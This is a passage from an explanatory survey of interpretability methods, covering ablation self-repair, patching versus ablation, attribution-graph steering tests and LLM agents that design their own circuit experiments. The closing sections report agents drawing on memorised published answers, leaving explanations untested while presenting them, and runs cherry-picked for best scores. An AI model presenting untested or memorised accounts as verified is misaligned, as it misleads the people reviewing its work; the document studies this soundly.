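This is promising, but Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is smaller, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. Their examples of harmful divergence come from networks built for the purpose, so they don't show how often the problem spoils experiments on language models.

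### When the network compensates

False failures arise most often in ablation tests. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed individual attention layers from a language model and found that another layer compensated. This occurs even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce backups. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the model's leading answer. This is another possible source of compensation, because these layers may reduce the score less when an ablation has already weakened that answer.

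Suppose an account correctly says that an attention head adds 3 points to the lead of "are". The experimenter ablates the head and the lead only falls from 3 to 2. There are at least two possible reasons. A *backup* might stay inactive until the head's contribution falls below 1 point and then add 2. Alternatively, a *counterweight* might always subtract two-thirds of whatever the head adds, while other parts add a constant 2. Removing the head would then also remove the subtraction. A full ablation can't distinguish these explanations, but halving the head's contribution can:

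| Head's contribution | Lead with a backup | Lead with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* and concluded that much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights. They asked four language models from different families whether simple factual statements were true. They paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as a true statement with its false version. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer.

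They then changed the main neurons by a controlled amount, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes its value from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them. Within this range, the contribution of a later part of the network roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and γ is the strength of the coupling to them. A counterweight has a negative γ. With own = 0 and γ = −2, for example, it subtracts 2 points normally, contributes nothing at the halfway point, and adds 2 points after the swap. An experimenter who compared only the first and last values might conclude that the network had activated a backup.

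Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a reliable coupling. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main neurons. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted most of the variation at two intermediate values that Ahmad and colleagues had held out. Couplings also tended to be stronger where the network's weights linked a direction more closely to the main neuron, which suggests that the intervention did not create the couplings.

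The same analysis helps explain why zero, mean and resampling ablation can give different results. Suppose a neuron's value is 4.5 on one statement and 5.5 on its partner. Setting the neuron to zero moves it far outside its natural range. Since the midpoint is 5, zero corresponds to λ = 10 for the first statement, which greatly strengthens the signal that the experimenter meant to remove. For the second, it corresponds to λ = −10, which reverses the signal and makes it much larger.

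Ahmad and colleagues may overstate how general their explanation is. In the large models, they studied a single true-or-false task and selected directions whose weights were associated with words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights, but the other three did not fit this pattern. Backups could still account for some of the compensation.

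If a backup causes the compensation, the head was supplying 3 points of the lead, and the ablation understates its normal role. If a counterweight causes it, the ablation measures the head's net effect correctly. The account may then be right about the head but wrong to omit the counterweight, which was already active before the ablation.

### Where patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can also disagree when no other part of the network compensates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a simple explanation. It compares activation patching with weight ablation, which edits the network's weights to delete a part's contribution on every input.

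Suppose several parts add independently to the score that decides the answer, and one part contributes *a* on one input and *b* on another. Patching that part from the first input into the second changes the score by *a* − *b*, the difference between its two contributions. Deleting the part on the second input (ablation) changes the score by −*b*, which depends only on its contribution there. The size of one change therefore doesn't limit the size of the other.

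For example, suppose two parts of a model each add 3 points to the lead of "are" over "is" after "keys" and subtract 1 point after "key". If nothing else affects the lead, it is 6 after "keys" and −2 after "key". Patching either part from "keys" into "key" raises the lead from −2 to 2, which changes the answer from "is" to "are". Deleting either part leaves leads of 3 and −1, so both answers stay the same. An experimenter who only patched might think that each part controls the verb, while one who only deleted parts might think that neither matters.

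If a part contributes the same amount on both inputs, patching it has no effect, but deleting it could change the answer. The position-carrying connection in Miller and colleagues' compiled program is one such part.

The formulas follow almost immediately from these assumptions. In this model, the disagreement doesn't depend on editing weights, because setting the same contribution to zero during a run would have the same effect. The doubtful assumption is that changing one part leaves the others unchanged, which is false when other parts compensate.

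Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Across 39 ablations, its predictions were usually worse when the removed part interacted more with other parts (a rank correlation of −0.83). A clear line separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 cases, but not in the next 25. The theory therefore gives good reason not to treat patching and ablation as interchangeable, but these experiments don't show how much their results usually differ in a language model.

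### Telling a bad account from a bad intervention

When patching a learned direction succeeds, the simplest check is to patch the whole state at the same place. This requires no training and copies values that the network computed, although the surrounding activations still come from the other input. If patching the whole state has little effect, the direction's success might be a false pass, or the state might contain real features whose effects cancel out.

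Researchers can also compare the altered activations with natural ones. Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point in the natural range and looking for units that switch on only after the intervention. In their constructed example, the answer no longer changes once the activation is moved, which reveals the hidden pathway.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates part of this check. It measures how far an activation is from the average, allowing for how much activations normally vary, and flags distances above 2. This threshold needs to increase with the number of dimensions. If activations have 64 dimensions and follow the bell-shaped distribution that the library assumes, a typical activation will have a distance of about 8, so a fixed threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything.

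Experimenters who use ablation should check whether any disturbance of the same size would do similar damage. Kousar and Zia (2026) ran this check in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a study of image classifiers. They replaced one block's output with its average, then repeated the test with the same changes shuffled among the block's channels. Shuffling preserves the size and location of the disturbance but breaks its relation to what the block computed.

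In the smallest MambaVision model, real and shuffled ablations reduced accuracy by almost the same amount on average. Ablating individual blocks did little damage, so there was little room for a difference. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one. A drop in accuracy is better evidence for an account if it is clearly larger than the drop from a shuffled ablation.

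After a failed ablation, the experimenter can look for compensation by holding other parts at their normal values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) defines the repair that a part provides as

repair = score after ablation − score after the same ablation with that part frozen

In the earlier example, freezing either the backup or the counterweight reduces the lead after ablation from 2 to 0. The repair is therefore 2 in both cases, and partial ablation is still needed to tell the backup from the counterweight. Freezing every part in turn would also be slow, so the paper looks for parts whose ablation does more damage once the main parts are gone. The increase in damage correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests.

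The experimenter shouldn't dismiss a failed prediction just because some unknown part might have compensated, since that excuse could save any account. A better defence is to identify the compensating part and show on new inputs that freezing that part restores the predicted effect. Even then, an account that claimed to describe the whole mechanism must be revised to include it.

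## Steering tests of attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original network and test it by changing features in that network. The graph and the test use the same features and the same fixed attention patterns, so the test is not fully independent and some of the agreement is guaranteed in advance.

### From a replacement model to a readable graph

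The replacement model used by Ameisen and colleagues is a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the network's running list of numbers at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The imitation of the MLP output at layer L is

ŷ_L = W_{1→L} a_1 + W_{2→L} a_2 + ... + W_{L→L} a_L

where a_k holds the activations of the features at layer k, and each W is a matrix of learned weights. Training minimises the squared difference between this imitation and the true output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million, with 235 active.

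To study one prompt, the analyst freezes the attention patterns (how much each head draws from each token) and the factors that keep activations at a standard scale. A feature's input is then an exact weighted sum of whatever came before it, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, explain. The connection from feature s to feature t is

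A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w depends on the weights and the frozen attention. The correction terms that make the two models' outputs match appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own.

Pruning relies on a measure called influence. The analyst takes the absolute value of every connection's weight and scales the weights into each node to sum to 1. A node's influence on another is the product of the weights along each path between them, summed over all paths. If 40% of B's input comes from A and 50% of C's comes from B, the path through B gives A a 20% influence on C. The default settings keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves roughly one connection in 500.

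The analyst then groups the surviving features by hand. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into a single box. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

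### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature is awkward to steer because it writes to many layers. If the experimenter simply added its contribution at each layer during a run, some effects would count twice, since the change at layer 2 might already cause part of what the feature is supposed to add at layer 3. *Constrained patching* avoids this as follows:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
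2. Choose a new value for the feature, usually the negative of its normal value, and choose the last layer to patch.
3. At each patched layer, add the change in the feature's contribution to the recorded MLP output, and hold the output at that value.
4. Let the MLPs in later layers respond normally, but keep all attention patterns as recorded.
5. Measure the activations of the other features and the probabilities of possible answers.

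The result of a steering test depends on the layer where the patch ends. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond that promote "A", then "DA", then "DAG". Those later layers can respond if the patch ends before layer 13, but if it covers them, their MLPs are held at their recorded outputs and can't pass the effect on. However, a patch that ends too early leaves out some of what the steered feature writes.

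*Iterative patching* recalculates the affected features inside the patched layers, so it includes their effects on each other. But it does this with the replacement model, and errors accumulate as it repeatedly converts activations into features and back. Hanna and colleagues' library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option, so two researchers who report steering the same feature may have run different tests.

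### Direct effects and knock-on effects

Suppose that in an attribution graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the model's answer. A has an activation of 4 and supplies 2 of the 5 units of B's input. Reversing A's activation to −4 changes its contribution from 2 to −2, so B's input falls to 1.

The fall in B is almost inevitable because it comes from multiplying the change in A by the same weight that the analyst used to draw the connection. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct interactions, and that confirmation is guaranteed if the patch ends at the layer where B reads its input. The replacement model defines both A's output and B's input, and the frozen attention only carries the signal between them.

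The effect on C is a better test. For C to change as predicted, the original network's MLPs must respond to the change in B much as the replacement model does. The table compares the graph's prediction with the result in a network that makes no use of B:

| | Before | After reversing A, according to the graph | After reversing A, if the network ignores B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
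| C | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Lead of the answer | 3 | −1 | 3 |

Only the last two rows differ. These rows show *knock-on effects*, which reach their target through at least one intermediate feature. Ameisen and colleagues say these effects are the part of the graph that steering really tests.

Even a fall in the answer's lead may not confirm the chain, because A may also have a direct connection to the output, as every group of features does in the acronym graph. Reversing A could then lower the lead whether or not B and C are involved. The experimenter can check by reversing A while holding B at its original value, which should remove most of the effect if it runs through B.

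Cross-layer transcoders also shorten the paths in an attribution graph, which leaves fewer knock-on effects to test. On one analogy prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. Shorter paths make the graph easier to read, but more of what it shows is nearly certain to pass a steering test.

The best-known steering result comes from the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. In the Dallas example, suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features instead made the model answer "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) regards this as a partly independent check. The original network produces the answer, so a replacement model that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur. But the features being changed still belong to the replacement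 model, so the test does little to check its choice of units.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic test of their graphs, ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence, which includes its indirect paths to the output, predicted the size of the change better than its activation or its direct connection to the output did. This is some evidence that the indirect paths are real.

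Next they compared one feature's influence on another with how much the second changed when they ablated the first. They patched from the first feature's layer to two layers later and averaged the results over 20 prompts. The Spearman correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the feature pairs in the same order. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

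This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which others, but the test is less demanding than it looks. Both measures ignore sign, so a graph that showed excitation where the network has inhibition could score just as well. The pairs also include directly connected features, for which agreement is nearly guaranteed. A correlation calculated only for pairs without a direct connection would be a better test of indirect effects.

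In a third experiment, the researchers made the same change in the original network and in the replacement model for that prompt, with correction terms included and attention frozen in both, and compared the models' internal states one layer later. The two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If two responses have equal size and a cosine similarity of 0.8, their squared difference is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared size of either one, so the figures are consistent with a replacement model that gets the size of the response about right but its direction somewhat wrong.

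The match worsens over later layers. The direction drifts gradually, while the size can end up far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen scaling factors are part of the cause, because the original network readjusts the scale of its activations after a change and the replacement model does not. Larger transcoders were slightly less faithful in direction and had worse errors in size, although they reproduced the network's normal activations better and had more interpretable features.

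The replacement model is least reliable in later layers, which is a problem for steering tests because knock-on effects usually appear there. The researchers note that this unreliability seems at odds with the success of their steering experiments.

### What counts as a pass

Part of the explanation may be that the steering experiments require less precision. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features and check whether other groups and the answer move in the expected direction. A graph's predictions are much finer, down to the effect of each feature at each layer.

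Researchers running these tests also try several end layers for the patch and report the one with the largest effect. Suppose an irrelevant feature moves an answer's lead by anything from −1 to +1, depending on where the patch ends. Choosing the most negative result will always make the feature appear to support the answer. A fairer test would fix the end layer in advance or run the same search on randomly chosen features for comparison.

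The researchers can also choose how strong to make an intervention. Setting features to zero often has too little effect on the output, so they multiply the features by −1 or a more negative number. In the acronym example, multiplying the single feature in the "A" group by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, while multiplying it by −5 had a visible one. The researchers suspect that they need stronger interventions because each one captures only part of the mechanism. This is plausible, but strong interventions can also put the network into states that normal inputs never produce.

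The simplified diagrams also have no sufficiency score. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure one because the diagrams deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect a maths problem. They do score pruned graphs for completeness. For another acronym prompt, the graph scored 0.70 with the default settings, which kept 55 nodes, and 0.87 with 236 nodes. But these scores measure how much of the graph's computation comes from identified features rather than errors, not whether the original network could produce the answer using only the parts in the diagram.

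### Adding 36 and 59

The most detailed example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of "calc: 36+59=". According to the graph, one pathway works out the last digit while others estimate the sum. In the last-digit pathway, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature. That feature activates "sum ends in 5", which combines with the estimate of about 92 to produce 95.

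Reversing either of the last-digit inputs weakened "6 + 9", "sum ends in 5" and the feature for 95, but left the estimate of the sum mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features weakened the estimate but left the last-digit features mostly intact. The weakening of "6 + 9" was almost guaranteed by the intervention, but the later changes are downstream effects that support the claim that the model uses separate pathways.

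The answers also changed. Reversing the "6" features made the model confidently answer 98. The first digit stayed the same, as the account predicts, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9 = 18. By the same pattern, reversing the "9" features should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

Both answers fit the broad claim that damaging the last-digit pathway changes the last digit but not the first. The doubling rule has much less support. If all nine wrong last digits were equally likely, the rule would match at least one of the two answers by chance about 21% of the time (1 − (8/9)² ≈ 0.21). The account also doesn't explain why the remaining digit would be counted twice. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt".

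### A wrong label that steering can't correct

The same example shows how a labelling error can survive these tests. When Ameisen and colleagues first labelled features from ordinary text examples, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

Steering on 36 + 59 can't reveal this mistake. The feature is active and promotes answers that end in 5. Under either label, reversing it should make 95 less likely and leave the estimate of the sum's size intact. Steering at different layers or strengths doesn't help, because both labels still predict the same result.

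The sum 27 + 48 = 75 can distinguish a "6 + 9" feature from a general "sum ends in 5" feature. The numbers being added end in 7 and 8, so a "6 + 9" feature should be inactive, and reversing it should do nothing. A "sum ends in 5" feature should be active, and reversing it should make 75 less likely. As with the pronoun feature mistaken for a plural-subject feature, the experimenter has to multiply the existing activation rather than add a fixed amount. Checking whether the feature is active would also settle the question, without any steering.

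There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and 1,000 of the sums end in 5. In 200 of those, the last digits being added are 6 and 9, in either order. The two labels therefore disagree on the other 800, or 8% of all problems. Ten problems chosen at random would include at least one of these about 57% of the time. But if an analyst only tests problems where the feature is active, none of those problems will distinguish the labels. Attribution graphs encourage this by showing only active features.

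A little algebra could also have raised suspicion. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two digits directly has an input of the form f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + constant. It follows that

f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9)

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that responds to 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 would therefore also respond to 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. A feature at this stage of the calculation can't respond to all the sums that end in 5 and no others, so the network needs an intermediate step like "6 + 9".

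Ameisen and colleagues could give the addition features precise labels because they could plot each one's activation over all 10,000 problems. Most language tasks have no such complete set of inputs. They expect labelling errors to be worse for features that represent, say, different shades of refusal.

### Blind tests in an image generator

A more demanding test lets the whole network respond and measures only the final result. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images from text in four steps. When they changed a feature, its transcoder computed the MLP output at that layer, and the rest of the network ran normally. The effect had to pass through 41 later blocks that the graphs don't cover. In ten experiments, annotators judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

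One graph contained a text feature that is active on "dog" and has negative connections to cat features. Mazur and colleagues hypothesised that it stops cats from appearing in pictures of dogs. They tested this on 36 images generated from dog prompts:

| Intervention | Images in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|
| Reverse the cat-suppressing feature | 0 of 36 |
| Reverse the dog features | 1 of 36 |
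| Reverse both, less strongly | 13 of 36 |

The account predicted the first result, because other features still represent the dog. But reversing an irrelevant feature would also have produced no cats, so the third result is more informative. It suggests that the suppressing feature contributes, although Mazur and colleagues point out that the combined intervention also used different strengths.

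An experiment on reflections included a useful control. A graph showed a strong connection between two reflection features in neighbouring layers. Suppressing the earlier one blurred or weakened reflections in many images. Suppressing two other features in that layer at the same strength, each with only about 1% as much direct influence, left all 85 images unchanged. The effect therefore didn't come just from disturbing that layer.

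The graphs also predicted when an intervention should work. Text features supplied 89.9% of the influence at the first step but 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none. However, earlier research had found that text matters mainly at the start of image generation, so one could have predicted this without the graphs.

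In another experiment, Mazur and colleagues tested whether the connections in a graph were needed to choose good features to steer. The model tends to draw objects in their usual colours, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others, chosen in different ways, and tested each set on 240 images. Suppressing the features chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for features chosen only because they tended to be active alongside the red feature. This difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the other set.

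The 82.1% success rate is weak evidence for the graph's specific connections, because a method that ignored connections did almost as well. Without that comparison, the rate would have looked like strong evidence for them.

Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs before choosing their case studies. They say they kept a graph if it suggested testable hypotheses, whether or not its interventions later worked. This guards against reporting only successes, but the cases aren't a random sample of graphs.

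### Editing the network behind the graph

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, deliberately created a mismatch between a network and its replacement model. They edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B to change a single fact, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, and then built an attribution graph of the edited model with a transcoder trained on the unedited one.

Two scores might reveal the mismatch. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the answer that the analyst can trace through features back to the input, rather than to an error node. The *completeness score* averages the explained share of each node's inputs, with more weight on influential nodes, so it gives credit for partial explanations. Over 20 edits, the replacement score for the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed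 appreciably on neighbouring facts.

The replacement score can drop much more than average completeness. Suppose the input passes through four features in turn before reaching the answer, and 30% of the first feature's input becomes unexplained. Only 70% of the answer now traces back to the prompt, so the replacement score drops by 0.3. But the other three features and the answer still have fully explained inputs, so if all five nodes count equally, average completeness drops by 0.3 / 5 = 0.06.

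An analyst who looked only at completeness could easily miss that the transcoder was out of date for the fact under study. The graph would still lead to the right answer, because the error nodes supply whatever the features fail to explain. A lower replacement score shows that something is missing but not what, and it is easier to notice when there is an earlier score to compare it with. The Eiffel Tower graph scored 0.49 after the edit, while an example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, for a different model with no such mismatch, scored 0.61.

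Friedman and Song then selected features whose role had changed after the edit and patched them in the unedited model. They reported every set of features, including the comparison sets, at its best strength and layer. Across 24 edits, the top 5% of selected features raised the new answer's score by 9.98 points, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen only for their influence in the graph. The drop in the old answer's score was less informative, at 42.4 points for the selected features and 41.3 for the most influential ones. With stricter selection, the most influential features lowered it more.

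If an analyst labels a group of features "Paris", suppresses it and finds that the model becomes less likely to answer "Paris", the result may show only that the group influences the answer. Making the model give a specific different answer, such as "Rome", is harder with the wrong features, so it is stronger evidence that the labels are right.

### Errors that the graph and the test share

Constrained patching can't reveal some of the parts missing from a graph, because it holds those parts fixed. For example, given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to this answer but doesn't show why attention heads attended to that word. In simple models, they attend to it because it comes right after the earlier "Aunt".

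Suppressing the "Sally" features should make the answer less likely, so the account passes this test. Suppressing the features for the first "Aunt" might normally change the answer by redirecting attention, but constrained patching prevents this because it keeps the attention patterns from the original run. Patching that lets attention change could show that the account omits this effect.

The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the token "B" and to a feature that is active after the correct option, but omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found features for correct answers only by investigating further by hand.

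Wrong connections can also survive steering tests, because the transcoder may combine steps that the network performs separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with one transcoder per layer showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds of feature reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version hid this reinforcement by merging the repeated Copenhagen features into features at layer 1. Suppressing the merged features should make "Denmark" less likely under either account. To distinguish the accounts, an experimenter would have to suppress the Denmark feature and check whether later Copenhagen activity weakens, but the cross-layer graph has no later Copenhagen features to measure.

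Steering on one prompt also can't show how widely an explanation applies. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts, so a graph that passes a steering test on one prompt may include a feature that plays no part in the next.

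## When the system under check chooses its own tests

An intervention test requires someone to choose the prompts, the features to change, how strongly to change them and how to score the result. When the person or program that produced an account also makes these choices, a pass is weaker evidence, because the choices can favour the account even if nobody means them to.

### How the choice of test produces false passes

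An account can falsely pass a test that reuses the data that suggested it. Suppose an analyst measures how much each of 100 features contributes to the lead of "are" over "is" on 20 sentences. No feature has an effect on average across all such sentences, but each raises the lead on some and lowers it on others, so its average over these 20 is rarely exactly zero. If the averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the largest will be about 0.5. The analyst labels that feature "plural subject", ablates it on the same 20 sentences and sees the lead drop by 0.5 points, as the account predicts, but the expected drop on 20 new sentences is zero.

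Another way is to try settings until one works. Suppose a wrong account has a 5% chance of passing at any one combination of prompt, layer and strength. The chance that it passes at least once in twenty independent tries is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

In the earlier calculation, an account had a 59% chance of being right before the test. A pass raises that to 97% if f = 0.05, but only to 69% if f = 0.64. Someone who sees only the successful run can't tell which figure applies. Neighbouring layers and strengths tend to give similar results, so real tries are seldom independent, and f usually rises less than it would if they were. Reporting the layer with the largest effect is a search of this kind.

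Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, show how much searching over interventions can raise the success rate. They grouped features of Gemma-2-2B under labels such as "Texas" and "Austin", then suppressed the groups for one US state and amplified those for another, to see whether the model would name the other state's capital. It did for about 31% of 2,450 pairs of states when they used one fixed strength and all the groups for the city, state and capital. They then tried all seven combinations of the three kinds of group and searched for a better strength when a swap failed. The rate rose to 72.8% when they counted a pair as a success if any attempt worked.

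The result still has some value despite the search, because Birardi and Paulo ran a similar search with random features. Random sets with the same number of features in each layer succeeded for only 0.7% of pairs. Each pair got three random draws rather than seven combinations, but seven independent draws with the same per-draw success rate would still succeed for only about 1.6% of pairs.

An analyst can also choose a test that rival accounts would pass. If Birardi and Paulo had only checked whether the original capital became less likely, their labels would have passed, but so would random features. In three of the four kinds of question they studied, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. Only the harder requirement, that the model give a particular new answer, distinguished the labelled features from random ones.

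### An agent that designs its own experiments

These problems matter more when a language model proposes the account, designs the experiments and interprets the results. Haklay and colleagues built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. For each component of a known circuit, the agent reads the results so far, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It can inspect attention, patch activations, write new prompts and check which words a component's activations favour, and it decides when to stop.

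They tried it on six published circuit analyses:

- the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and again in Pythia-160M
- the greater-than task in GPT-2 small
- completing acronyms in GPT-2 small
- recalling the colours of objects in GPT-2 medium
- tracking which object is in which box in LLaMA-7B

The circuits had 8 to 64 components. A GPT-5 judge matched each of the agent's explanations to a published one.

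The agent's explanations often agreed with the published ones, though rarely for a whole circuit. But a much simpler "one-shot" method did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation, without letting it run more experiments. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component and often tested its ideas on new kinds of sentences, such as ones where people talk instead of giving something. Either those experiments added little, or comparing the explanations with published ones couldn't show what they added.

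The published answers were not always reliable either. One head in Pythia had been labeled a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label, as the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that repeated the published label would have scored higher.

It might also have done so from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. For the box-tracking task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one. None of this was obvious from the agent's work, which never mentioned recognising the indirect-object task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still contained mistakes.

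One test of how much the agent relied on memory mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain its performance. The stable accuracy below that level is harder to interpret, because the agent may have filled gaps from memory or may still have been able to detect the pattern in the mixed results.

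After analysing each component, the system groups those that seem to share a function. Claude does this from the written descriptions alone and runs no experiments, so any mistake in a description carries over into the groups.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The experimenter swaps the weights that decide where each head looks, then separately those that decide what it writes, and averages the two changes in the output to get a distance between the heads. If a is a head's average distance from the rest of its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is

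s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, s is about 0.33. Scores near 1 mean a tight group, and negative scores mean the head fits better in another group.

Across five of the tasks, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21 for the published groups, from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's groups, and from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groups. The score measures whether heads belong together but not what they do, so swapping the names of two groups would not change it.

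The researchers reasonably suggest using this score to pick the best of several runs, but the winning score is then no longer an independent test. On the acronym task, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02 over fifteen attempts, but the best scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published grouping. Reporting only the best attempt would make an unreliable agent look better than the experts.

### Where the agents' own tests failed

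Khan and colleagues tried to reduce the problem of memory by leaving out the indirect-object task and using many different circuits. They started from 84 short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. Other researchers had used compiled versions of these programs to train more realistic networks. The program behind each network gives the correct role of all 163 components.

Their agent examines a component, proposes a role for it, writes a plan for testing the proposal, runs the test in code and decides whether the evidence supports the proposal. After a failure, it revises the proposal and tries again, up to three times. The same model does every step. The table compares four models used as the agent. People rated the test plans for a sample of 17 components.

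| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

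Most failures came after the hypothesis stage. On the same sample, the three commercial models' hypotheses averaged 1.94 out of 2 for how well they fitted the agent's observations. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran but often tested the wrong thing or only part of the claim.

One network marks words typical of spam, and its first MLP detects those words one at a time. An agent proposed instead that the MLP combines information from earlier words to find spam patterns at particular positions. It planned to patch the MLP at the spam words, fix one neuron at its average and see whether performance dropped. Performance should drop either way. Changing the earlier words while keeping the spam word would have distinguished the two accounts.

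If none of the three proposals survives testing, the agent keeps the latest as a tentative explanation. Because an untested explanation can read as well as a tested one, Khan and colleagues rightly want failed and incomplete tests to stay visible to human reviewers.

The accuracy scores aren't much evidence about testing either. Removing all the tests lowered the share of correctly described tasks by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without their fixed procedure. It intervened on only 15 of them and never loaded four. Yet it described the overall task as accurately as the structured agent using the same model. It could often infer the task from example inputs and outputs, but those provide little evidence about the mechanism.

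Models that scored well on the small networks didn't always explain a larger one well. Claude correctly described eight of the ten components in a Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers, and GPT-5.4 correctly described six. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it.

### How far a circuit moves with defensible choices

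A human analyst also has many choices to make before the final test begins. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it would change with another sample. They studied three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

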